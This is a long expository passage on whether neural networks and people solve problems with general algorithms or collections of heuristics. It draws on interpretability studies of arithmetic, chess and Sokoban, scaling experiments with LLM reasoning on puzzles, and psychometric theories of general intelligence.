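These neurons could be described both as a bag of heuristics and as an algorithm. The circle with two positions computes whether the answer is even, which is one of the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But adding remainders on a suitable set of circles is also an exact method for numbers within a fixed range. The useful difference is whether the rules cover every case systematically, and Llama's seem to do so only in part. To change the model's answers by moving its activations around the circles, Feucht and colleagues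 had to use signals ten times as strong as natural ones, which they take as a sign that other parts of the network also contribute.

### Whether symbols, text and code use the same neurons

A model's accuracy on a calculation can depend on how the calculation is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested Llama 3 8B on 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It got 96.9 per cent right as Python code, 75.4 per cent as ordinary symbols and 65.3 per cent as word problems. They wanted to know whether the model used separate neurons for each format.

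When the most important neurons were identified separately for each of the three arithmetic formats, a core group was shared by all three. The overlap was largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, while less important neurons were more specific to one format. Switching off the shared neurons severely damaged arithmetic in all three formats, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

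The researchers then looked at calculations that the model got right as code or a word problem but wrong as symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The model therefore had neurons that could produce the right answer in the failed format, but it had not activated them properly. The result is weaker evidence about the calculation itself, because some of these neurons write out the answer, and copying them may only have transferred a finished result.

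The evidence is also mixed on whether the shared neurons follow the same rules in every format. On average, only 30.6 per cent fell into exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure ranged from 54 per cent for addition to 20 per cent for multiplication. Many neurons fall into several types, and partial agreement was much higher. A shared core seems well supported, but its rules may vary with the format.

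### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Chess networks that play well in a single forward pass are a better test of whether networks search than arithmetic, which follows a fixed procedure. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero represents future moves. They used puzzles in which the best move depends on what the player will do on the next turn.

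Patching activations showed that the square where the player's next move would land was unusually important for choosing the current move. Some attention heads carried information between the squares of the two moves. A simple probe could also predict the player's next move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with one clearly best line of play. Together, the patching and probe results suggest that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

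The network might still have learned patterns that span several moves, such as a sacrifice followed by checkmate, without a general way of looking ahead. Later work on Leela makes that explanation somewhat less likely. In 2025, Diogo Cruz reported that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it considered alternative lines of play. But this behaviour depended strongly on the position, and a general search procedure would need to work even in positions unlike those in the training games.

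The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a search procedure or a model of the puzzle. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning they feed their activations back into the same layers, which lets them work on a problem over several rounds.

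Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, how the player would later move onto it and which way they would push a box off it. The probes revealed a route that the network built over several rounds and revised when it encountered problems. The network extended some parts of the route forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the player tended to follow it.

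These networks also solve more puzzles when they get extra rounds of computation before the first move. Extra time would help a search but not a fixed set of immediate responses. The individual steps can still be very simple, such as extending a route by one square in the same direction until something blocks it.

### Accurate predictions without the general rule

Other networks make accurate predictions without having learned the rule a person would use. One of them, trained only on lists of moves, predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that its activations contained information about the whole board. When they altered this information, the predicted moves changed to match. The network seemed to have learned the board and the rules for updating it.

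In 2024, another group found that the network kept track of the board using many narrow rules, each concerned with a few squares. Nikankin and colleagues point out that such rules could be enough for Othello but are unlikely to cover all of arithmetic. An Othello board has only 64 squares, whereas numbers can be any length. So a network may track the board accurately with a method that would fail on a larger one.

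Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a similar possibility with planets. In a 2025 paper, they trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict a planet's next positions accurately. They then gave it a little further training to predict the force on the planet. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance, for example, reduces the force to a quarter. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should have needed little extra training. Instead, its predictions of force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched these predictions, they got nonsensical ones that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

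The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without having found the most general rule, but it doesn't show that the network had only a bag of heuristics. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a network that had learned to fit ellipses would also fail this test. Its rule for orbits would be compact and fairly general, though less useful than Newton's for other questions in physics.

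### When networks memorise and when they generalise

Whether a network learns a general method or memorises cases depends partly on its training. Researchers have studied this using *in-context learning*, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, and every coin in training comes up heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. A memorising solution stores these two probabilities and infers from the tosses so far which one probably applies. A general solution estimates the chance of heads from the proportion of heads so far, adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count to avoid extreme guesses.

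| Tosses so far | Memorising solution's chance of heads | General solution's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 68% | 60% |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 80% | 52% |

After three tosses of a training coin, 68 per cent is the best possible estimate. But 52 heads in 100 tosses suggest a fair coin, which never appeared in training. The memorising solution is then badly wrong because it is limited to its two stored coins, and the one that lands heads more often fits slightly better.

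In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained transformers on a more complex version of this task, with sequences in which each symbol depended on the one before. The networks moved between memorising and general solutions depending on how many kinds of sequence they had trained on, how long training had lasted and how much of a sequence they could see. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explains such changes. A simplified form of their idea is

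advantage of memorising = N × s − D × k

where N is the number of training examples, s is how much better memorising predicts each example, D is the number of tasks to memorise and k is the cost of storing each one. Suppose s is 0.02 bits and k is 20 bits. With ten tasks, memorising takes over after 10,000 examples. With 1,000 tasks, it takes over after a million. The delay is even longer if memorising also becomes less useful as the number of tasks grows. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before networks switched to memorising did grow faster than the number of tasks.

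Longer training favoured memorisation in these experiments, but it can also favour a general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, and only much later learned a general method that treats addition as rotation around a circle. The usual explanation is that the general method is harder to find but works with smaller parameters, which the training rewarded. The result therefore depends on which solution is easier to reach and which one the training favours once both are available, as well as on the length of training.

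The same trade-off may explain why language models use partial rules for arithmetic. About half a million pairs of whole numbers have a sum below 1,000, and most rarely appear in text. Storing every answer would take up much of the network, while an exact method may be hard to learn. A rule about even numbers or last digits takes up little space and helps with a large share of the sums.

### Whether search itself consists of heuristics

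These findings have led some researchers to propose a broader *heuristics hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network does in a forward pass can be broken down into simple rules learned from the training data, and that networks handle new problems by combining these rules in new ways. On this view, networks can still search or plan, but they do so through combinations of rules, much as the Sokoban network could build a route by repeatedly extending it one square.

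The main objection to the hypothesis that trained networks are collections of simple rules is that it would fit any network, because enough simple rules can reproduce any computation. A chess program runs on logic gates that each follow a simple rule, but describing it as a collection of gates doesn't help explain how it plays. One supporter accepted that the broad hypothesis is hard to refute and defended a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand each rule. But people who understand each rule may still not understand how thousands of them work together.

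The hypothesis would be easier to test if it limited how the rules combine. A critic suggested, for example, that each rule should depend on fewer than five others, or serve fewer than five purposes. The 6 + 9 part in Claude might break the second limit, since it is active in sums, tables and journal citations.

The two sides can read the same experiment with ciphers differently. In a *shift cipher*, each letter is replaced by the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which is common on the internet, turns "stay" into "fgnl". Akshara Prabhakar, Tom Griffiths and Tom McCoy tested how well GPT-4 could decode such ciphers when it wrote a chain of thought. It did unusually well with a shift of 13, as one would expect if it relied on familiar cases. It also did better with short shifts than with most long ones, which counting through the alphabet with occasional slips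 would explain. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time, a letter shifted by one place is decoded correctly 98 per cent of the time, and a letter shifted by 12 places only 78 per cent.

The researchers interpreted the advantage of short shifts as a sign of noisy reasoning. A supporter of the heuristics hypothesis replied that a rule for finding the next letter, applied repeatedly, would give the same result. Both explanations seem to describe the same process. The rule alone is a heuristic, but applying it as many times as the problem requires is an algorithm.

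The existing evidence therefore can't refute the broad hypothesis, but it counts against the stronger claim that networks contain only immediate responses to familiar patterns. Such responses wouldn't explain why the Sokoban networks improve with extra time, or why altering a plan changes what the player does. The evidence is also somewhat biased towards finding simple rules, because researchers can recognise a neuron for even numbers much more easily than a procedure spread across many layers. A more informative test would be to change a game's goal or rules and check whether the network can still plan without much retraining. A general search procedure should need only the new goal or rules, while a network that relied on multi-move patterns would have to learn new ones.

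## What happens to people and language models as problems get larger

If general methods work only on small problems, people and language models should fail quickly as an unfamiliar kind of problem gets larger, but keep succeeding at much larger sizes on a familiar kind. Researchers can test this from behaviour, without looking inside a network, by setting larger and larger versions of the same puzzle.

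### Touring cities and packing a bag

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw short round trips, or tours, through 10 or 20 points on a page. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours. People's tours were close to the best known ones at both sizes, and much shorter than those of three well-known simple algorithms. Matthew Dry and colleagues later tested people on up to 120 points, which allow nearly 3 × 10^196 tours, and found that the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

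The number of points can be a poor measure of how hard it is to find the shortest tour. On a flat map, the shortest tour always visits the outermost points in their order around the edge, so 120 points arranged in a ring are no harder than ten. MacGregor and Ormerod found that difficulty depended on how many points lay inside the boundary. The person has to decide when to leave the edge to visit these points.

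People do much worse at the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. It asks which items to pack so that their total value is as high as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 kg | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 kg | 24 | 4.8 |

A sensible heuristic is to pack the item with the highest value per kilogram first. That item is A, which leaves no room for anything else and gives a total value of 30, while packing B and C instead gives 48.

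In 2016, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts gave people small knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. Only a minority found the best selection, even though twelve items allow only 4,096 selections, fewer than the number of tours through nine cities. Success fell as the problems became harder by a measure from computer science. Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues then used a yes-or-no version, which asks whether any selection within the limit reaches a target value. People took longer and made more mistakes when the target was near the threshold between easy to reach and obviously out of reach, even though the number of items hadn't changed.

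People's results on tours and knapsacks differ partly because the two are scored differently. A tour that is slightly too long counts as near-optimal, while a knapsack selection counts as correct only if it is the best one. In a later experiment, Franco and colleagues also asked people whether a tour shorter than a given length existed, and mistakes again increased near the threshold. People's skill at drawing tours therefore doesn't extend to every question about them.

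### Small sums and large ones

Mental arithmetic seems to contradict the claim about size. Most adults recall that 3 + 4 is 7, and work out 47 + 38 by a method they learned at school. Here the stored answer serves the small problem and the more general method serves the large one. (The recall half of this is disputed. Catherine Thevenot and Pierre Barrouillet have argued that adults solve the very smallest sums by counting, so quickly that they don't notice.)

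People recall the answers to small sums and calculate larger ones partly because small sums come up more often. There are 100 ways to add two single digits, and people meet all of them often, while there are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100. Instance theory predicts this division because recall can finish before calculation only if the answer is already stored.

The other reason is that column addition is a fixed procedure, not general search. Longer numbers take more steps, but each step is fixed, so the procedure never requires trying alternatives or backtracking. Like a sorting method, it does one narrow task exactly and works on inputs of almost any length.

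The measure of size that fits all three cases is the amount of trial and error left once a person has used everything they know about that kind of problem. This is small for a tour on a flat map and zero for column addition, but it can be large for a knapsack near its threshold. Simpler counts do not fit all three cases. People cope with an enormous number of possible tours but fail with a few thousand possible selections of knapsack items. They can also do additions that need many steps, yet they can fail on a knapsack with very few items.

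This explanation is nearly circular, since we could explain any failure afterwards by saying that much trial and error must have remained. It is informative only where researchers can measure the difficulty beforehand, as they did with interior points and distance from the threshold.

### Three regimes in Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple released a study of language models that varied the size of a problem while keeping its rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

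- the Tower of Hanoi
- a row of red and blue checkers that have to change places
- a river crossing similar to Hobbits and Orcs, with actors and their agents
- stacks of blocks to rearrange.

The study compared models with and without a long chain of thought, such as the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simulator checked every move.

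On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

Results on medium-sized puzzles help show whether reasoning models gain anything beyond what their base models could do with many attempts. Shojaee and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning nearly caught up with reasoning models on a standard set of mathematics problems when they could make many attempts with the same total number of tokens, but they didn't on medium-sized puzzles. The researchers also suspected that some mathematics scores reflect memorised problems, because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American school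 competition than on the 2024 edition, while human contestants did better.

More surprisingly, as the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of its token allowance left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help either. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

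### Long answers and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most clear-cut is that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Those results should be thrown out. The objection doesn't affect the smaller crossings or the other three puzzles.

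A second objection was that the answers were too long to write. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move. Twelve discs take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. But most models failed before nine discs, whose 511 moves need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a revised version and argues that the models chose to stop early. One had written that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

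Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, because the recursive solution is a standard textbook example.

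His last objection is the most useful for deciding what "larger" means. Shojaee and colleagues measured size by the number of moves, but a long solution can be easy to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every move. In the blocks puzzle, the number of possible moves at each step grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks, so a short solution may take much more searching. Models could write more than 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi and still fail on shorter plans in other puzzles. People show the same difference between column addition, which follows a simple rule, and the knapsack problem, which requires searching.

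In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) likewise argue that very long puzzles mostly test bookkeeping. They tested 24 models on logical proofs of at most a few pages, for which there is no standard algorithm. Some of the hardest tasks were too difficult for every model. On one set of problems, o4-mini, which had scored 99.5 per cent on the 2025 school competition, wrote correct proofs for only 6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the larger related model o3. Models can therefore fail on a problem even when its statement and solution are both short.

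### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeated this kind of test with later models and gave rather different impressions. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best, solving about 80 per cent of all the puzzles, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with just over 70 per cent. Average success dropped most sharply between the third and fourth levels, but individual puzzles differed a great deal.

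| Puzzle | Levels that all six models solved | What happened above them |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1–2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at level 4 |
| Measuring water with two jugs | 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 1–2 | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1–3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
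| Sudoku | None | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved level 1 |

No model was best at everything. If a single general ability had limited their performance, we would expect the models to rank in roughly the same order on every puzzle. However, Utsho and colleagues appear to have recorded only one result for each model, puzzle and level, so chance could account for some of the differences in ranking. They also marked any departure from the required output format as a failure, which may explain why such strong models failed the easiest Sudoku. Their example of a correct solution to the jug puzzle stops one step early, with 2 and 5 litres in the jugs instead of the required 4 litres in one of them.

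The second study, *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is more informative because it isolates one kind of reasoning. The researchers gave models a list of equalities between variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. They varied the number of variables and the proportion of pairs whose equality was stated. The table shows each model's highest error rate across those proportions with 144 variables.

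| Model | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2, without extended reasoning | over 90% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, tested as a model without extended reasoning | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning | about 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1% |

The best models' performance therefore declined only gently over a range of problem sizes in which other models failed almost completely, but it may decline further on larger problems. When Zheng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 problems with 200 variables, its error rate rose above 10 per cent at the hardest proportions, even when it had only one question to answer.

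The hardest inputs were much shorter than the longest ones. With 144 variables there are 10,296 pairs, and if the list states every equality, any question can be answered by looking up one line. DeepSeek-R1 had most trouble when the list contained about 70 equalities, around the point where the chains linking two variables are longest. DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning had most trouble near 360, where the variables are just joining into a single group. As with knapsacks, difficulty peaks near a threshold, and the number of items predicts it poorly.

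Both studies came out in spring 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so neither measured the problem size at which those models begin to fail.

### Accumulating errors or a change of method

When a model fails on a large puzzle, it may have followed the right procedure and slipped somewhere along the way. If each step is correct with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of completing T steps is

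P = p^T

A language model may fail on larger problems because small errors accumulate. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would complete 100 steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. It may also have abandoned the procedure and started to guess or use a rough rule. Checking can catch slips, but a model that has stopped following the procedure has to be brought back to it.

Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse in performance as a sign of a change of method. But accumulating errors can cause a collapse that looks just as sudden, because each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves.

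| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 11 | 2,047 | almost 0% | 13% | 81% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

A model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would go from fairly reliable to nearly useless at the Tower of Hanoi with four more discs, without changing its method.

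Zhang, Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern more directly in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025). They wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each with 30 versions that repeat an operation between one and 30 times. In all ten open models they tested, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose. This fits accumulating errors, but they measured only whether accuracy fell consistently, which many other explanations also predict.

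Zhang and colleagues also tested a more precise prediction by joining unrelated questions in pairs. If a model answers one question correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, it should get both right 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The models' results were far from this prediction, so the test did not support the formula. Some of the discrepancy is probably noise, because they collected only eight answers per question, and seven correct answers instead of eight would noticeably change the prediction.

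The chains of equalities are clearer evidence, because we can compare error rates at different lengths. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 0.04 per cent of the time when two variables were three links apart. If every link carried the same risk of error, the rate at seven links should be about 0.09 per cent. It was actually 0.78 per cent, more than eight times as high. So the risk per link rose as the chain grew, perhaps because the model also had to find the right chain among many others. These rates are so small that a few mistakes could change them a lot.

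DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning was wrong 4.4 per cent of the time for one link, 58 per cent for two and about 85 per cent for three. This pattern suggests that the model usually answers "not equal" unless the list states the equality directly. That rule works for one link but fails for every longer chain, so the behaviour looks more like a heuristic used outside its range than like guesswork. Zheng and colleagues call the results nearly random, but random answers to a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time.

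The models in the Apple study wrote shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles, which also suggests a change of method, because a model that kept following a procedure would write more as the puzzle grew. Lawsen's examples suggest that the change was sometimes a decision to abbreviate. So each explanation is probably true of some failures, but we can't tell which applies from accuracy alone.

### Checking the steps or handing them over

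If slips are the main problem, catching them should let a model go much further. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with a system called MAKER. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. MAKER asks a language model for one move at a time, each time giving it the current arrangement of discs and the rule for choosing a move. It repeats each request until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as a faulty format.

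Voting reduces errors very quickly. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is correct with probability p, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If the model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time (p = 0.99) and an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted (k = 3), the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a million. That gives roughly a one in three chance of finishing the 20-disc puzzle. With k = 4, the chance of finishing rises to about 99 per cent. Without voting, it would be about 1 in 10^4577. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

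MAKER shows that length alone doesn't make a task impossible for a language model. It doesn't show that the model could plan a million moves, because the researchers supplied the rule for choosing each move and split the task into pieces. They couldn't do the same for a puzzle in which the right next move can only be found by searching.

*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking also helps with a wider range of tasks. In its system, one part carries out the steps, another checks them against the rules, and a third decides when to go back. Average accuracy on 86 kinds of task, including sorting and long division, rose from 26.8 to 93.8 per cent. Some of that gain came from extra training, but *PRIME* identifies checking as the largest contributor. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used checking during training, with a logic program that rewarded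 small models for each valid new deduction. On one set of logic puzzles, this raised accuracy by up to 15.4 percentage points more than rewarding only correct answers.

Models often have the knowledge needed to catch their own mistakes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models put faulty steps into their proofs and then rejected the same steps when asked about them separately. So the error rate for a step depends on what else the model is doing, which may be why chains of reasoning get worse faster than the simple formula predicts.

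Letting a model write and run code is another way to remove the slips, because the computer carries out the steps. A puzzle that needs many moves then counts as small if a short, fast program solves it, as in universal search. If there is no such program, the model can still write a general search, but the number of possibilities to check explodes as it does in any other general search.

A model's success depends on the kind of procedure a problem requires as well as the procedure's length. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 new programming problems, each built around one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale solved 92 per cent of those that need only a direct method, such as trying every case. It solved 49 per cent of those that need *dynamic programming* or a similar technique, which builds the best overall answer from the best answers to overlapping parts.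 In these problems, the model has to work out how to divide the task before it can carry out any steps. In MAKER, the researchers divided the task for the model.

### Answering without written steps

Without a chain of thought, a model has to reach its answer in a single forward pass. On the chains of equalities, the highest error rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 was over 90 per cent in the version without extended reasoning and about 1 per cent in the version with it.

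In late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured the single-pass limit by giving models mathematics problems and requiring an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a good school competitor three and a half minutes. Across successive models, the human time for problems they could solve about half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the exact number of minutes.

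In early 2026 he tested questions that combine several facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which a certain scientist died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of questions with two links and 34 per cent of those with three. With four links, every model was at or near chance. The model could recall the separate facts, so the difficulty was in using one answer to look up the next within a single pass.

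The number of layers does not completely fix these limits. Greenblatt found that recent models did better on the mathematics problems when the question was repeated several times or followed by meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers. Neither adds information or written reasoning, but both give the network more places in the text at which to compute. Older models gained little from this, so it seems that models have to learn to use the extra places.

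### Task length in different fields

Unlike puzzles, most useful work has no clear size. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing.

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across several fields. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software tasks, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

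This is hard to explain if a single capacity for long tasks sets the limit in every field. It fits the second part of the claim better, since models went furthest in the fields where developers had given them the most practice and could check answers automatically. But human time also measures difficulty differently from field to field. People find a button on a screen almost without effort, so a task that takes them one minute may involve a lot of visual work they don't notice. Horizons on screen tasks were also growing at about the same rate as those in software, perhaps because some shared ability was improving or because developers were training models for both.

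## Can the general part be separated in people?

People who do well in one field tend to do well in others. Someone with a large vocabulary is usually better than average at arithmetic and at copying patterns with coloured blocks. Many psychologists explain this by proposing a general ability that people use in every field. If this ability exists, tests, training or brain damage might separate it from specialised skills.

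### The general factor

A group of Scottish people took a standard set of eleven mental tests, and the table shows the correlations between their scores on four of them. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. In block design people copy patterns with blocks, and in digit span they repeat lists of digits.

| | Vocabulary | Block design | Arithmetic | Digit span |
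|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block design | 0.45 | | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.44 | | |
| Digit span | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.47 | |
| Loading on *g* | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

All the correlations are positive. Charles Spearman noticed the same thing in school marks in 1904, and psychologists have found it in almost every set of mental tests since. He proposed that each score depends partly on a general factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to the test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*.

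If *g* were all that two tests had in common, their correlation would be the product of their loadings on *g*. For block design and arithmetic that is 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.48, close to the actual 0.44. For arithmetic and digit span it is 0.38, well below the actual 0.47, perhaps because both tests involve holding numbers in mind. Psychologists therefore usually add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores on intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021).

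These figures describe differences between people and don't show how any one person solves a problem. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two interpretations of such a factor. It may be like temperature, which makes the readings on a row of thermometers rise together, or like an economic index, which only summarises changes that have other causes.

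### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will be correlated if they use some of the same mental processes, even when no process is common to all of them. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25, which is half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician who analysed the scores would find a strong general factor.

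Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into *process overlap theory*. They suggest that the widely shared processes control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Tests of reasoning use more of these processes than tests of vocabulary do. In simplified form, the theory says that

chance of a correct answer = chance that attention is good enough × chance that the specialised skill is good enough

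A person with values of 0.5 for attention and 0.9 for a specialised skill answers correctly 45 per cent of the time. Perfecting the skill would raise this only to 50 per cent, so weak attention limits people's performance in every field.

Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 unrelated abilities: 50 for controlling attention and 50 each for reasoning, verbal and spatial problems. A typical question on a verbal test drew on six attention abilities and 14 verbal ones, and a typical reasoning question drew on 14 attention abilities and six reasoning ones. The simulation contained no single general ability, but a statistical model with *g* at the top fitted the scores almost perfectly.

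The simulation shows that *g* need not come from one mechanism, but the simulated mind still has a general part, made of many small pieces. Each test had 100 questions, and every question used a different random selection of processes. With these settings, the chance that a whole test would miss a particular attention process is about three in a million. Every test score therefore depended on nearly all 50 attention processes, and a person's total across them worked much like a single general ability.

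Evidence from people gives the theory mixed support. It predicts that several separate attention processes should each explain some of *g*. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier datasets, only one of the three attention measures did so, which they attribute mostly to weaknesses in the original studies. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, measured how much 237 young adults slowed down when they had to ignore a distraction, switch tasks or discard outdated information. These delays correlated only weakly with reasoning scores (0.02 to −0.22). General slowness predicted the scores somewhat better (−0.17 to −0.36).

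*Mutualism*, the explanation that van der Maas and colleagues favour, starts from abilities that are unrelated at first and help each other to grow. A child who knows more words can follow explanations of harder problems, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They describe the growth of each ability, xᵢ, with an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

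growth rate of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach by itself, which depends on the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is when the ability reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

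Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other, so that each reaches its own limit plus 0.2 times the level of the other. A person whose limit is 10 for both will reach 12.5 in both. Someone with a limit of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning will reach about 16.7 and 13.3. The second person reasons better than the first only because of a larger vocabulary. Across a population, this makes the abilities correlated even if the limits are not.

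If every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a single factor that affects all tests equally. Psychologists therefore can't distinguish the two explanations using tests taken on one occasion, and have to follow people over time.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

In 1941 Raymond Cattell proposed two general factors in place of one. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) defines *fluid ability* as the use of deliberate procedures to solve new problems that a person can't solve from existing knowledge. In a typical test, people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern. *Crystallised ability* is the knowledge and skill that people gain through experience and education, and it is tested with questions about facts or word meanings.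 Cattell thought that fluid ability levels off in early adulthood and then declines, while crystallised ability can keep growing for much longer.

In his *investment theory*, people use their fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallised ability. It is the closest theory in psychology to the three-part claim, because it has a general ability for unfamiliar problems, a store of knowledge for familiar ones, and a process that uses the first to build the second.

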